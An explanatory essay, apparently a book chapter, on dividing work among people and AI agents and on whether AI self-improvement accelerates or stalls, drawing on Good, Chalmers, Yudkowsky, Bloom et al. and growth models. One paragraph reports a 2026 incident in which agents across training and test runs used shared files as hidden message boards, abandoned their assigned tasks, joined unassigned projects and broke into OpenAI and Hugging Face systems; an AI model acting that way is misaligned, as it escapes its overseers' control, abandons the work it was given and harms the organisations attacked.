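The research organisation Ought (2020) tried dividing the checking of an argument, rather than its production, among several people. An expert read a film review and made a true or false claim about it. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims, and supported those with short quotations. A second expert added quotations as counter-evidence. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step of the argument and estimated whether it held. The group accepted a claim only if its judges passed every step.

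The judges did no better than chance when they saw no argument. With two levels of argument, they accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, for an accuracy of 69%. Calling every claim false would have scored 51%. However, Ought chose the cut-offs for passing a step after seeing the data, and other reasonable cut-offs gave accuracies between 55% and 67%. The judges also disagreed widely about the same steps.

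Some failures were more informative than the scores. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. It was supported by quotations in which the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", meaning to insult adults. The evidence of their real age was spread over the whole review, so no short quotation could convey it. Judges also often failed to notice that a step lacked evidence. Ought hoped that longer arguments with simpler steps would fix much of this. They might, but meaning that depends on a whole text is difficult to divide into parts.

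### The cost of working together

Fred Brooks managed the development of a large operating system at IBM. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later, a claim that became known as Brooks's law. Experienced members have to stop and train the newcomers, someone has to divide the work again, and everyone has more people to talk to. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk, so 8 people form 28 pairs and 32 people form 496. Brooks recommended small teams organised like surgical teams, with one person doing the central work and specialists assisting.

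In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) tested this with AI agents. Teams of 1 to 32 agents built eight web applications, such as a shop and a library catalogue. The number of tokens used per agent fell as teams grew to about eight, then rose again. This is only weak evidence about the best team size, because the total number of tokens kept rising as teams grew, and adding an agent that did almost nothing would lower the average. Wu and colleagues also built a version of Brooks's surgical team, which did work of similar quality to other arrangements with a similar number of tokens but took longer.

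Members of a group can also fail to share what they know. Suppose everyone on a hiring committee knows the same three strengths of one candidate, while each member knows a different strength of another. The second candidate may be better, but the committee will tend to talk about the first. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 analysis of many experiments on this problem, which found that groups spent much more time on facts everyone had than on facts only some members had. These groups were also far less likely to reach the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information. *Consilience* also describes a 2025 test of 15 language models on 65 problems of this kind. The models failed in much the same way, and stronger models were not reliably better at pooling what they knew.

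Even two agents can do worse than one. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) gave pairs of agents different views of problems that either agent could have solved alone. The pairs did worse than a single agent with the whole problem, partly because they sometimes made up facts that neither had mentioned.

In the broadest comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising a team. Each team had the same tools and total computing budget as a single agent. On financial analysis, where agents could examine different parts of the evidence separately, a team with a coordinator did 80.8% better than one agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. On web search, a team whose agents communicated directly with one another did 9.2% better.

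When agents worked separately and a program simply combined their results, mistakes multiplied by a factor of 17.2. Having a coordinator check the work first reduced this to 4.4. Teams also tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could solve about 45% of a task.

Kim and colleagues tested whether dividing a fixed budget of work among a team gives better results, so each member had less to use than an agent working alone. Smith's workshop, however, had the labour of ten men instead of one. A team that does badly in this kind of test may still do something that no single member can, if somebody is willing to pay for all of them.

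### Finding the right split

Somebody also has to decide how to divide the work, and this may be harder than the work itself. Pin-makers arrived at their eighteen operations over generations, and ASML mainly contributes by choosing the parts and making them fit. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the steps of their puzzle in advance. They leave open whether some important problems have no suitable division, or have one that is too difficult to find. In a preliminary experiment, they let agents propose ways to split up the multiplication of large numbers and vote on the proposals. They called the results promising, but people learned long ago how to divide multiplication into steps.

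Sunehag points out that organising a group can take a great deal of work even when its task is simple. For instance, there are 3,628,800 ways to assign ten jobs to ten workers, one each. If an assignment can be tested only by whether the whole project succeeds, finding the right one could take millions of attempts. If a manager can test each worker at each job separately, 100 tests are enough, so Ashby's arithmetic applies to organising the team as well as to solving its problem.

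AI agents sometimes organise themselves, though not always for the purpose their users intended. Sunehag describes an incident from 2026 in which agents in hundreds of separate training and test runs used shared files as message boards. Later agents read the messages, abandoned their own tasks and joined projects that no person had assigned. These projects led to break-ins at OpenAI's research systems and at the AI company Hugging Face.

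In September 2026 a much larger team, of about 10,000 OpenAI agents, worked for 88 hours and proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time in three dimensions when a smooth force acts on the fluid. According to Sunehag, the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. A group of 10,000 has about 50 million pairs, so if each message went to one recipient, at most one pair in 18 communicated directly. A person reading day and night at 250 words a minute would need roughly 700 years to read everything the agents wrote, but a mathematician can follow the result by reading only the proof.

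This is strong evidence that a group of AI agents can produce intellectual work well beyond what people had managed with earlier tools. It is harder to say how much the division of labour contributed. Sunehag notes that a group may outperform each of its members and still need more total work than one system with their combined resources. To separate the effect of dividing the work from the effect of using so many tokens, researchers would have to give a single agent the same 130 billion tokens and enough time to use them.

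## The case that improvement compounds

Gains compound only if the product is better than its maker at making products. A team of agents can prove a theorem that no member could prove alone, yet be no better at assembling the next team. In this section, the maker is an AI system, or a research organisation that uses AI systems, and the product is its successor.

In 1965 I. J. Good gave the classic argument that this would happen, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and reasoned as follows:

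1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore design machines better than any person could.
3. It could therefore design a machine better than itself, and that machine could do the same.

I. J. Good thought that a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity would unquestionably lead to an "intelligence explosion", and that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

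Step 3 needs a further reason, and the philosopher Chalmers (2010) gives one in *The Singularity*. If people designed the first machine, it is no better than the best machine people can design. A machine that designs better than people do could exceed that limit, and so build something better than itself.

One remaining problem is that Good compared the machine with individual people, not with organisations. A machine might outdo every engineer in a company and still be unable to improve on the company's work. Running many copies of the machine might solve this, if the work can be divided well among them. The other problem is that the chain of improvements continues only if each gain in intelligence also brings a large enough gain in the ability to design.

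### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers splits the argument into three premises. The equivalence premise is that people will build a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. One of his reasons is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster.

The extension premise is that soon after people build a human-level machine, there will be a machine more intelligent than any human. Chalmers requires that people build the human-level machine by an "extendible" method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but it is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce geniuses. Copying a human brain in software might not be extendible either, since a more accurate copy is only more like the original. Machine learning is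 a better candidate, because people can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. So far, more computation, more data and better algorithms have repeatedly produced more capable language models.

The amplification premise is that machines slightly beyond human level will lead to machines far beyond it. Chalmers defines "far beyond" as being as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. His argument assumes that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems, which he calls the proportionality thesis. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%, however many generations follow.

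Chalmers calls this the most crucial assumption in the argument, and he is right. A machine can be better than people at everything, including design, and the process can still end at 21%. His evidence is that small differences in design ability among people seem to produce large differences in what they design. Turing, for example, helped to create the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. This comparison of two people at one moment is suggestive, but it doesn't show that a designer 10% better than Turing would have produced a successor 10% better again.

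The thesis also depends on how one measures intelligence. Suppose capability grows tenfold with each generation. On a scale that counts powers of ten, successive generations would score 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the gains would shrink from 100% to 50% to 33%. Chalmers accepts that the argument will fail on some scales and asks only that it hold on a scale that fits ordinary judgements of intelligence.

Chalmers also offers a version of the argument that avoids the word "intelligence". It needs one ability that improves itself, such as programming, and a second ability that people care about and that rises with the first. Better programmers might write programs that are even better at programming. He leaves open whether those programs would also become better at medicine or diplomacy.

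### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recast the proportionality thesis in terms of investment. An AI system can use its intellectual work to improve its own algorithms or obtain more and faster computers. The improved system can then do more intellectual work, and Yudkowsky asked how large the return is on each round of this reinvestment.

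He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, some of which split other atoms. Let k be the average number of neutrons that one neutron leads to in the next round. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes.

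In AI, a low k gives what Yudkowsky calls an intelligence fizzle. Chalmers's shrinking series is an example: each gain is half the one before, so k is 0.5. A k slightly above 1 gives steady exponential growth like that of the world economy, and Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson. A k well above 1, with quick reinvestment, gives Good's explosion.

How quickly output is reinvested matters as much as k does. A small share of the neutrons in Fermi's reactor came out late, from the decay of other atoms, and without them k would have been 0.9946. If k had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI system that improves by rewriting its software can reinvest much faster than one that has to wait for a new chip factory.

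Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns comes from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If intelligence became much harder to improve as it rose, each advance should have taken far longer than the last.

Yudkowsky's second argument is based on brain size. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same thinking with less energy. If extra thinking were of little use, the animal's descendants would do best to keep a smaller brain and use the saved energy elsewhere in the body. Instead, human brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and now use about a fifth of the body's energy. Yudkowsky concludes that better ways of thinking made a larger brain more worthwhile, at least over that period. The increase was also modest, which counts against theories that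 every step up in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware.

Farming, science and computers all brought large returns, but people have never been able to reinvest those returns in their own brains by speeding up neurons or redesigning memory. Yudkowsky therefore expects the growth of an AI system that can redesign itself to be much steeper than anything in human history.

He acknowledges that this evidence is indirect. The human record covers one line of descent, and much of the gap between people and chimpanzees may come from a single change, the ability to accumulate knowledge across generations. Improving a program by engineering also almost certainly differs in difficulty from improving a brain by mutation. The evidence makes it less likely that intelligence stalls just above the human level, but it doesn't give a value for k.

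### A growth model

Economists have a standard equation for this kind of question, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research drives economic growth. In a common form it is:

dA/dt = c × A × R^a × A^(−b)

A is the level of capability, dA/dt is how fast it rises, R is research effort, and c is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent a measures how much extra effort helps. If a is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed of progress, and if researchers often duplicate each other's work, a is lower. The exponent b measures how quickly research gets harder as capability rises. If b is 0, a fixed amount of effort keeps producing the same percentage growth. The larger b is, the faster that percentage falls as capability rises.

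With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of capability takes 2^b times as long as the last. If b is 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.41 times as long as the one before, so progress slows.

Now suppose the AI systems do the research themselves and effort rises in step with capability, so that R = A. The equation becomes:

dA/dt = c × A^(1 + a − b)

The proportional growth rate of A is now c × A^(a − b). Each time A doubles, this rate is multiplied by 2^(a − b), so each doubling takes 2^(b − a) times as long as the one before. If a is greater than b, the doublings speed up. If a is less than b, they slow down, and if the two are equal, growth is exponential.

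If a = 1 and the first doubling takes one year, the total time depends on b. With b = 0.5, each doubling takes 2^(−0.5), or about 0.71, times as long as the one before. The total, 1 + 0.71 + 0.5 + 0.35 and so on, stays below 1/(1 − 0.71), or about 3.4 years, however many doublings there are. With b = 1.5, each doubling takes about 1.41 times as long as the one before, and the total grows without limit.

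| Value of b | Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Time for 20 doublings (about a million-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1.5 | 75 years | 2,470 years |

Capability increases without end in all three rows, since another doubling always follows, even with b = 1.5. Chalmers's chain of ever better machines could therefore exist without progress fast enough to be called an "explosion". He saw that the argument needs a separate reason to expect the steps to come quickly, and suggested that the machines would run on much faster hardware than brains.

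The first row shows what the equation gives, which no real machine could match. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) shows that if capability grows at a rate proportional to a power of itself, it reaches infinity in a finite time when that power is above 1, but never when it is 1 or less. Here the power is 1 + a − b, or 1.5. In the first row, the twentieth doubling would take 12 hours, and each later one would be shorter. Long before that, electricity, cooling, the speed of moving data between chips or some other constraint would limit the pace. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, notes that in finite systems such growth typically bends into an S-shaped curve well before the point where the equation gives infinity. Nobody knows where the bend would come for AI. Even if growth levelled off after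 ten doublings, capability would have increased a thousandfold in little more than three years.

Whether the first row counts as recursive improvement under Sunehag's definition depends on whether work means research effort or machine time. Each time capability doubles, research effort also doubles and the time per doubling falls to 0.71 of its previous value, so the total effort per doubling rises by 41% and the row does not qualify. If the extra effort comes from better programs on the same computers, however, the row qualifies when work is measured in machine time, because the machine time per doubling falls by 29%.

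Yudkowsky's reading of evolution also looks different in this model. He judged that roughly constant pressure from natural selection raised intelligence at a steady or slightly increasing rate. A steady rise from constant effort means b = 1. If the system then does its own research, with a = 1, growth is exponential, which is exactly on the border. Only the slightly increasing rate puts b below 1 and gives an explosion. Exponential growth could still be extremely fast, but the evolutionary evidence is too rough to show which side of the border AI would fall on.

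### Why effort might keep pace with capability

The model's least realistic assumption may be R = A. Research effort has usually come from people, and it takes decades to raise and train more of them. Keeping computer chips improving at their historical pace now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues point out that a company with AI researchers could run 18 times as many within hours by moving computers from other tasks. They estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, after roughly 15 months the company could run 18 times as many AI researchers for about the same cost. These figures cover only the researchers' thinking, and experiments would still take time and equipment.

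They also distinguish three ways in which AI systems could improve their successors, each modelled on human history. AI systems can change their own code and design, as evolution changes genes. They can produce proofs, tools and training data that later systems use, as people pass on culture. Or they can specialise and use the time saved to support a larger and more specialised group. People relied mostly on culture and specialisation because their genes change slowly. An AI system's design can change in days, so design changes could matter far more for AI than genetic changes have for people.

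### Measuring the strength of the loop

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, replace R = A with separate links that researchers could try to measure. Their A is algorithmic efficiency, or how little computation it takes to train a model of a given ability. Better algorithms produce more capable models, more capable models add to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. With the number of human researchers and the supply of computers held fixed, progress accelerates if:

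(return to research) × (response of effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

Each response is the percentage change in one quantity when the other changes by 1%. The return to research is the ratio a/b from the simple model. If the other two terms equal 1, the condition reduces to a > b.

Good was therefore wrong to write "unquestionably". Even if machines took over all AI research, the product could still be less than 1, and progress would then slow down unless people kept adding computers or other resources.

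In a rough calculation in the paper, Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, which makes the return to research 1. They measure capability on an index that the research group Epoch AI builds from the results of many tests. On these figures, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

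Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9% a point, based on Anthropic engineers' reports of a fourfold speed-up over 16 points of progress. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold speed-up over the same 16 points. They think the engineers probably overestimated their speed-up, but also that the gain per point has been rising.

The result depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well. The paper cites one estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold. If effort still tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. The calculation is therefore only weak evidence that AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration. In a 2026 note for the AI evaluation group METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the economists behind the paper, wrote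 that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

The condition also leaves out money. More capable models bring in more revenue, which pays for more computers and data to build even more capable ones. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strengths of the research and financial loops add together. If the research loop had a strength of 0.6, financial loops with a combined strength above 0.4 would be enough for acceleration, though the financial loops would work more slowly because data centres take time to build.

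Acceleration might also be limited to a few abilities. The research loop needs only the skills that improve algorithms, and programs can often check this work automatically. AI systems could quickly get better at optimising code and proving theorems while improving slowly at work whose results are harder to judge. This is a concrete form of Chalmers's question about whether other abilities would improve along with programming.

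### Delays and shared progress

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) includes a delay like the one that mattered in Fermi's reactor. Its model defines a reproduction number for AI research as the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which research gets harder. A small extra gain leads to larger gains in later systems if this number is above 1, and its effect dies away if the number is below 1.

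In this model, adding researchers or computers speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number. A laboratory can therefore advance very quickly while still below the threshold, and progress may look ordinary even in one that has crossed it.

The time needed to develop each new system also limits how fast gains can multiply, however quickly the research goes. Each development cycle can multiply an extra gain by at most the reproduction number. If that number is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the gain needs at least ten months to double. To go faster, the laboratory would have to shorten the cycle or strengthen the feedback.

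Burtsev then considers several laboratories that learn from one another. Suppose there are two, and each gain in one leads to a further gain of 0.6 in the same laboratory and 0.5 in the other. Neither could sustain growth alone, because 0.6 is less than 1, but together their reproduction number is 1.1, so their gains compound.

Even if Hanson is right about Engelbart, and no small team can pull far ahead by improving its own tools, improvement could still compound across a community. In that case the AI industry, rather than any single laboratory or machine, would be the maker that builds systems more capable than itself.

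## The case that gains shrink or stall

Many people accept that a product can surpass its maker but doubt that such gains will keep building on one another. They expect each step to need more work than the last, or something other than intelligence to limit progress. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argued that philosophers who expect self-improving AI to rapidly become far more intelligent than humans have not supported their assumptions about growth. In this section, "the maker" means whoever does the research, whether people, AI systems or both.

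### Being intelligent and making intelligence

In a 2021 *New Yorker* essay, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued against the idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine would know how to build a more intelligent one. The idea seems to assume that a person with an IQ of 300 could work out how to give somebody an IQ of 350, and Chiang saw no reason to believe this. There have always been a few extraordinarily intelligent people, but none has found a way to make others equally intelligent. His argument conflicts with Chalmers's thesis that the ability to design intelligence rises in proportion to intelligence.

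Chiang also imagined a program as capable as an average programmer but a hundred times faster. He compared running it for a year to locking an average person in a room for a century with a single programming task. The person would write a lot of code but might not think of a way to build a better mind.

In *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, the blogger cowtrix replied that 50 points is an unfairly large step. Going from 300 to 301 sounds easier, and fifty such steps cover the same distance. This argument works only if the later steps are not much harder than the first, which is the point in dispute. cowtrix's better reply is that AI developers can improve a model by giving it more computing power, without understanding the resulting network, whereas nobody can attach a second brain to a person. But computing power depends on chip factories and power stations, so the pace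 of improvement would then depend partly on how fast people can build those.

Chiang thought that recursive self-improvement happens to human civilisation and not to individuals, and de Vries mostly agrees in *Until Its Time Comes*. An engineer today can do far more than an equally gifted person could a thousand years ago, thanks to written numerals, printing and other people's discoveries. By the same reasoning, a machine working alone might improve itself no more than a lone genius does. The argument applies less well to thousands of AI systems that share their results, because they could form something like a society.

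### Programs that ran out of steam

AI researchers have been trying to build self-improving programs since the 1950s. Hall (2007) writes in *Self-improving AI* that their failures gave rise to a saying that it is a "bootstrap fallacy" to think a program could keep improving itself without limit. Programs that learned from experience could not learn outside a narrow area, and the more general ones relied on programmers for their knowledge.

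The best-known examples of stalled gains are two programs by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. AM, from the 1970s, started with about a hundred simple mathematical concepts and some 250 rules of thumb for combining them and judging the results. It rediscovered numbers, multiplication and primes, then found little else of interest. Its successor, Eurisko, could also invent new rules of thumb, but its progress stalled too.

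In 1983 Lenat and John Seely Brown explained why AM had worked at first. It formed new concepts by making small changes to short pieces of Lisp code. Simple mathematical ideas have short definitions in Lisp, so a small change often produced another meaningful idea. As the definitions grew longer, nearly every change produced nonsense. Ashby had warned that a search becomes hopeless when small changes stop having small effects.

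A more general argument concerns what Hall calls inductive bias, the assumptions a learner makes about what it will find. Strong assumptions let a learner learn quickly, but only where they hold. A learner that assumes little can in principle learn anything, but takes far too long. If every usable learner must give up some generality for speed, none can improve without limit.

Hall did not accept the conclusion. Evolution also has more possible designs to search as they become more complex, so by the same logic it should have stopped at single-celled life. He found the history of science even more convincing. Individual scientists get stuck in their assumptions, but others try different ones, and science as a whole has no known limit. If people could build one machine with human-level intelligence, they could build a scientific community of them. Hall therefore thought open-ended self-improvement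 was possible, but only for a community of machines at the level of research scientists, and that it would be slower than many people feared.

The early failures were specific to particular methods. In 2007 Hall expected the first human-level AI systems to be secretaries and truck drivers because automatic programming was so undeveloped, but programming has become one of the things language models do best. However, Lenat wanted programs that would keep improving on their own, and language models have improved with ever more chips, data and researchers, so their progress does not refute the saying about bootstrapping.

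A field can also keep advancing while each of its methods stalls. Sunehag describes an S-shaped pattern in which a new method develops slowly, then spreads and brings rapid progress, then yields less as people use up its opportunities. Another method can start the pattern again, so the field's continued progress depends more on the supply of new methods than on how long any one of them lasts.

### The rising price of ideas

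The best evidence that progress gets harder comes from economics. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, studied a range of industries, products and firms, using a simple equation:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measured growth directly and estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker. It then divided growth by the number of researchers to get research productivity, the amount of growth each researcher produces.

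The clearest example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) is the number of transistors that fit on a chip, which doubled about every two years for decades. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of researchers needed to maintain that pace rose more than 18-fold. Each researcher's contribution to the growth rate therefore fell to about an eighteenth of its 1971 level, a decline of nearly 7% a year. Across the US economy, productivity per researcher fell by about 5% a year, so research effort had to double roughly every 13 years to keep growth constant. The method probably overstates the decline for chips, because it leaves out other improvements the same researchers made, such as lower power use.

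Progress can stay steady while each step gets harder, as long as effort grows fast enough. Chip density doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, so each doubling took about 14% more work than the one before. The industry's research effort also grew by about 14% per doubling, so each doubling still took two years. If effort had grown by 30% per doubling, each doubling would have taken about 12% less time than the last. If effort had stayed constant, the time per doubling would have risen to nearly eight years after ten doublings.

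Density rose about three million times while the work per doubling rose 18 times. In the growth model where b measures how quickly research gets harder, that gives a b of about 0.2. Progress in that model speeds up if b is below 1 and research effort rises in step with capability. Chips easily met the first condition, so progress would have sped up if doubling their density had also doubled the effort going into chip research. But people did most of that research, and denser chips do not produce more people, so effort did not keep pace with density.

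For the whole US economy, Bloom and colleagues put the equivalent of b at about 3. With a constant number of researchers, each doubling of the economy's productivity would take about eight times as long as the last. Progress would slow even if research effort grew in proportion to productivity. Rising difficulty alone therefore does not determine whether AI progress would accelerate once AI systems do the research. That also depends on whether AI research is more like chip research or research across the wider economy, and whether adding researchers is enough without adding equipment.

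### The slowest step

Vinding argues in *When Machines Improve Machines* that machines designing machines would be a less radical change than it sounds, because people already use their newest tools to make the next ones. Vinding quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who in 2010 described Intel's engineers and computers together as a self-improving superintelligence. Intel used its chips to design better ones, but its growth had slowed as the company got larger.

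A company's growth is weak evidence here, because a chipmaker can run short of new customers while its chips go on improving. Vinding's more important point is that if a million times as many agents were suddenly writing software, the supply of chips and energy would soon hold them back. Making more of both takes mines, factories and power grids, so in his view the question becomes whether the whole economy can grow explosively. He accepts that the economy's growth rate has jumped before, but recent trends make him doubt that it will again.

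The computer designer Gene Amdahl is known for a formula, based on an argument he made in 1967, that describes this kind of bottleneck. If a share p of a process becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose an AI researcher spends nine days planning and programming an experiment, which then runs for one day. An AI system that plans and programs a hundred times faster finishes that part in about two hours. The whole cycle falls from ten days to a little over one, so it is only about 9 times faster. Running the experiment now takes up 92% of the time. Making the planning and programming another ten times faster would raise the total speed-up only from 9.2 to 9.9, and it could never exceed 10 while the experiment still takes a day to run.

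Other parts of AI development are even harder to speed up. Better chip designs are of little use until someone builds a factory that can make them. Data centres need land, electricity and permission. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition. Real-world trials may be the hardest of all. If a medical trial has to follow patients for five years, and the work before it takes another five, doing all the earlier work instantly would only halve the total time.

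Software has bottlenecks of its own. Suppose a model needs two kinds of computation, and AI systems find ways to make only one of them more efficient. The total computation needed falls quickly until the other kind makes up nearly all of it, then levels off. Cunningham and colleagues call this brief period of rapid progress a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model.

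Amdahl's formula assumes that the slow part stays the same. In practice, people can move to the slow part, AI systems can learn to do more of it, or researchers can find ways to need less of it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models the first two. In this model, AI research consists of many tasks, AI systems can do a share α of them, and the human researchers concentrate on the rest. With unlimited AI labour, research could exceed what the people would achieve alone by a factor of at most:

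(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is 0, no task can make up for another, and automating 90% of tasks gives at most a tenfold speed-up, as in Amdahl's formula. Even limited substitution raises this limit greatly, to about 370-fold at the value of 0.61 that Tadepalli uses.

Research gets close to that limit only if there is enough AI labour to do the automated tasks. If the number of chips is fixed, AI systems therefore have to do more work per chip as well as more kinds of task. Tadepalli calculates a rate of return for each of these improvements, and progress accelerates only if both rates are above 1. The estimate is 3.45 for the range of tasks but only 1.07 for work per chip, where plausible values run from 0.45 to 2.52.

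Progress accelerated in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. The share was zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. The simulations leave out the computing power needed for experiments and for training new models, and including it would probably lower the 49% figure.

### Whether thinking can replace computing power

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. A large population of AI researchers could speed up progress on existing hardware if they can make up for scarce chips by thinking harder. Otherwise, most of them would be waiting for experiments to finish.

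Economists describe this with the same elasticity, applied to research labour and computing power. If the elasticity is below 1, a fixed supply of chips limits how fast research can go, however many researchers there are. The research group Epoch AI used a figure of 0.7, taken from a study of labour and machinery in American factories. Forethought's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates the speed limits such figures imply. If labour and computing power start out equally important, the limit is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)) times the present pace, where σ is the elasticity.

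| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Fastest possible progress with today's chips |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times the present pace |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | about 100 times |
| 1 or more | no limit |

At Epoch AI's figure of 0.7, the limit is only five or six times the present pace. The table also shows that small differences in this number, which economists find hard to measure, greatly change the limit.

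Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily AI companies can replace computing power with researchers' labour. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. A company that can easily replace one with the other should respond by using far more computing power per employee. Whitfill and Wu looked for this response in 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, meaning that labour can easily replace computing power.

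Whitfill and Wu then considered that researchers may need experiments nearly as large as the leading models. Those models grew so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. When they allowed for this, the estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without more large experiments. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether small experiments can replace large ones.

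The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company used a third as much computing for research as for training its models. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs 10%. If the assumed ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, the results would not be affected, but they would be if the true ratio changed over time. Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is more vulnerable to this problem, because a fixed ratio implies that the number of large experiments each company could run never changed.

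An elasticity of exactly 1 removes the absolute limit, but limited computing power can still slow progress a great deal. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, consider a case where computing power accounts for about two thirds of research effort. Increasing labour by 1% then raises total research effort by only a third of a percent, which on their figures is too little for progress to keep accelerating on its own. They suggest giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing the results, which would be much better evidence than company averages.

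### Working around the bottleneck

Forethought's note gives several reasons to expect a weaker bottleneck in AI research than in factories. In most of the factory studies, the amount of labour per machine changed only about twofold, while automation could multiply research labour thousands of times. The studies also measured the effect of more workers, not better ones. In a survey the note cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

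Better ideas can also reduce the computing power that experiments need. If a new algorithm trains an equally capable model with half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that capability. Researchers can also stop unpromising experiments early or look for improvements that need little testing. Forethought argues that AI researchers need only one way around the bottleneck, so a sceptic has to show that none of them would work.

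A sceptic can reply that only experiments near the size of the leading models count, and that a fixed stock of chips can't run more of those. But over the past decade the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer of these experiments. Algorithms still improved at about the same rate. This is good evidence against an elasticity of zero. It is weaker evidence against a value such as 0.8, because the number of researchers also grew quickly and may have made up for part of the shortage.

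Small experiments can also miss what matters in large models. Cunningham and colleagues report one estimate that algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some methods apparently work well only with a lot of computing power, so researchers might wrongly reject them after a small test. If most future improvements are like this, better algorithms will have limited use until companies have more chips to train with. But researchers may have found so many such methods because they expected more chips every year, and with a fixed supply they might look for different ones.

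Forethought guesses that the elasticity is between 0.83 and 1, in which case the bottleneck would have little effect at first but could matter a great deal later. It gives a 10–40% chance that better software alone could have the effect of a 100,000-fold increase in training computation within a year. These estimates come from conversations and rough reasoning, not measurements, but they show that someone can take the bottleneck seriously and still think very rapid progress is possible.

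### Physical ceilings and slow returns

When returns slow, further improvement is always possible but takes more work, as when each doubling of chip density took 14% more work than the last, whereas at a physical ceiling no amount of work helps. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity for arithmetic, better programming can at most double its speed on that chip. Games can have logical ceilings too, since nobody can improve on the play of a checkers program that already plays perfectly.

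The limits in Forethought's table apply to the pace of research, not to how capable AI can become. At 32 times the present pace, a year of research would produce about three decades of progress, and research could continue after that. It would slow down later if new ideas kept getting harder to find, but the cause would be slow returns rather than the limits in the table.

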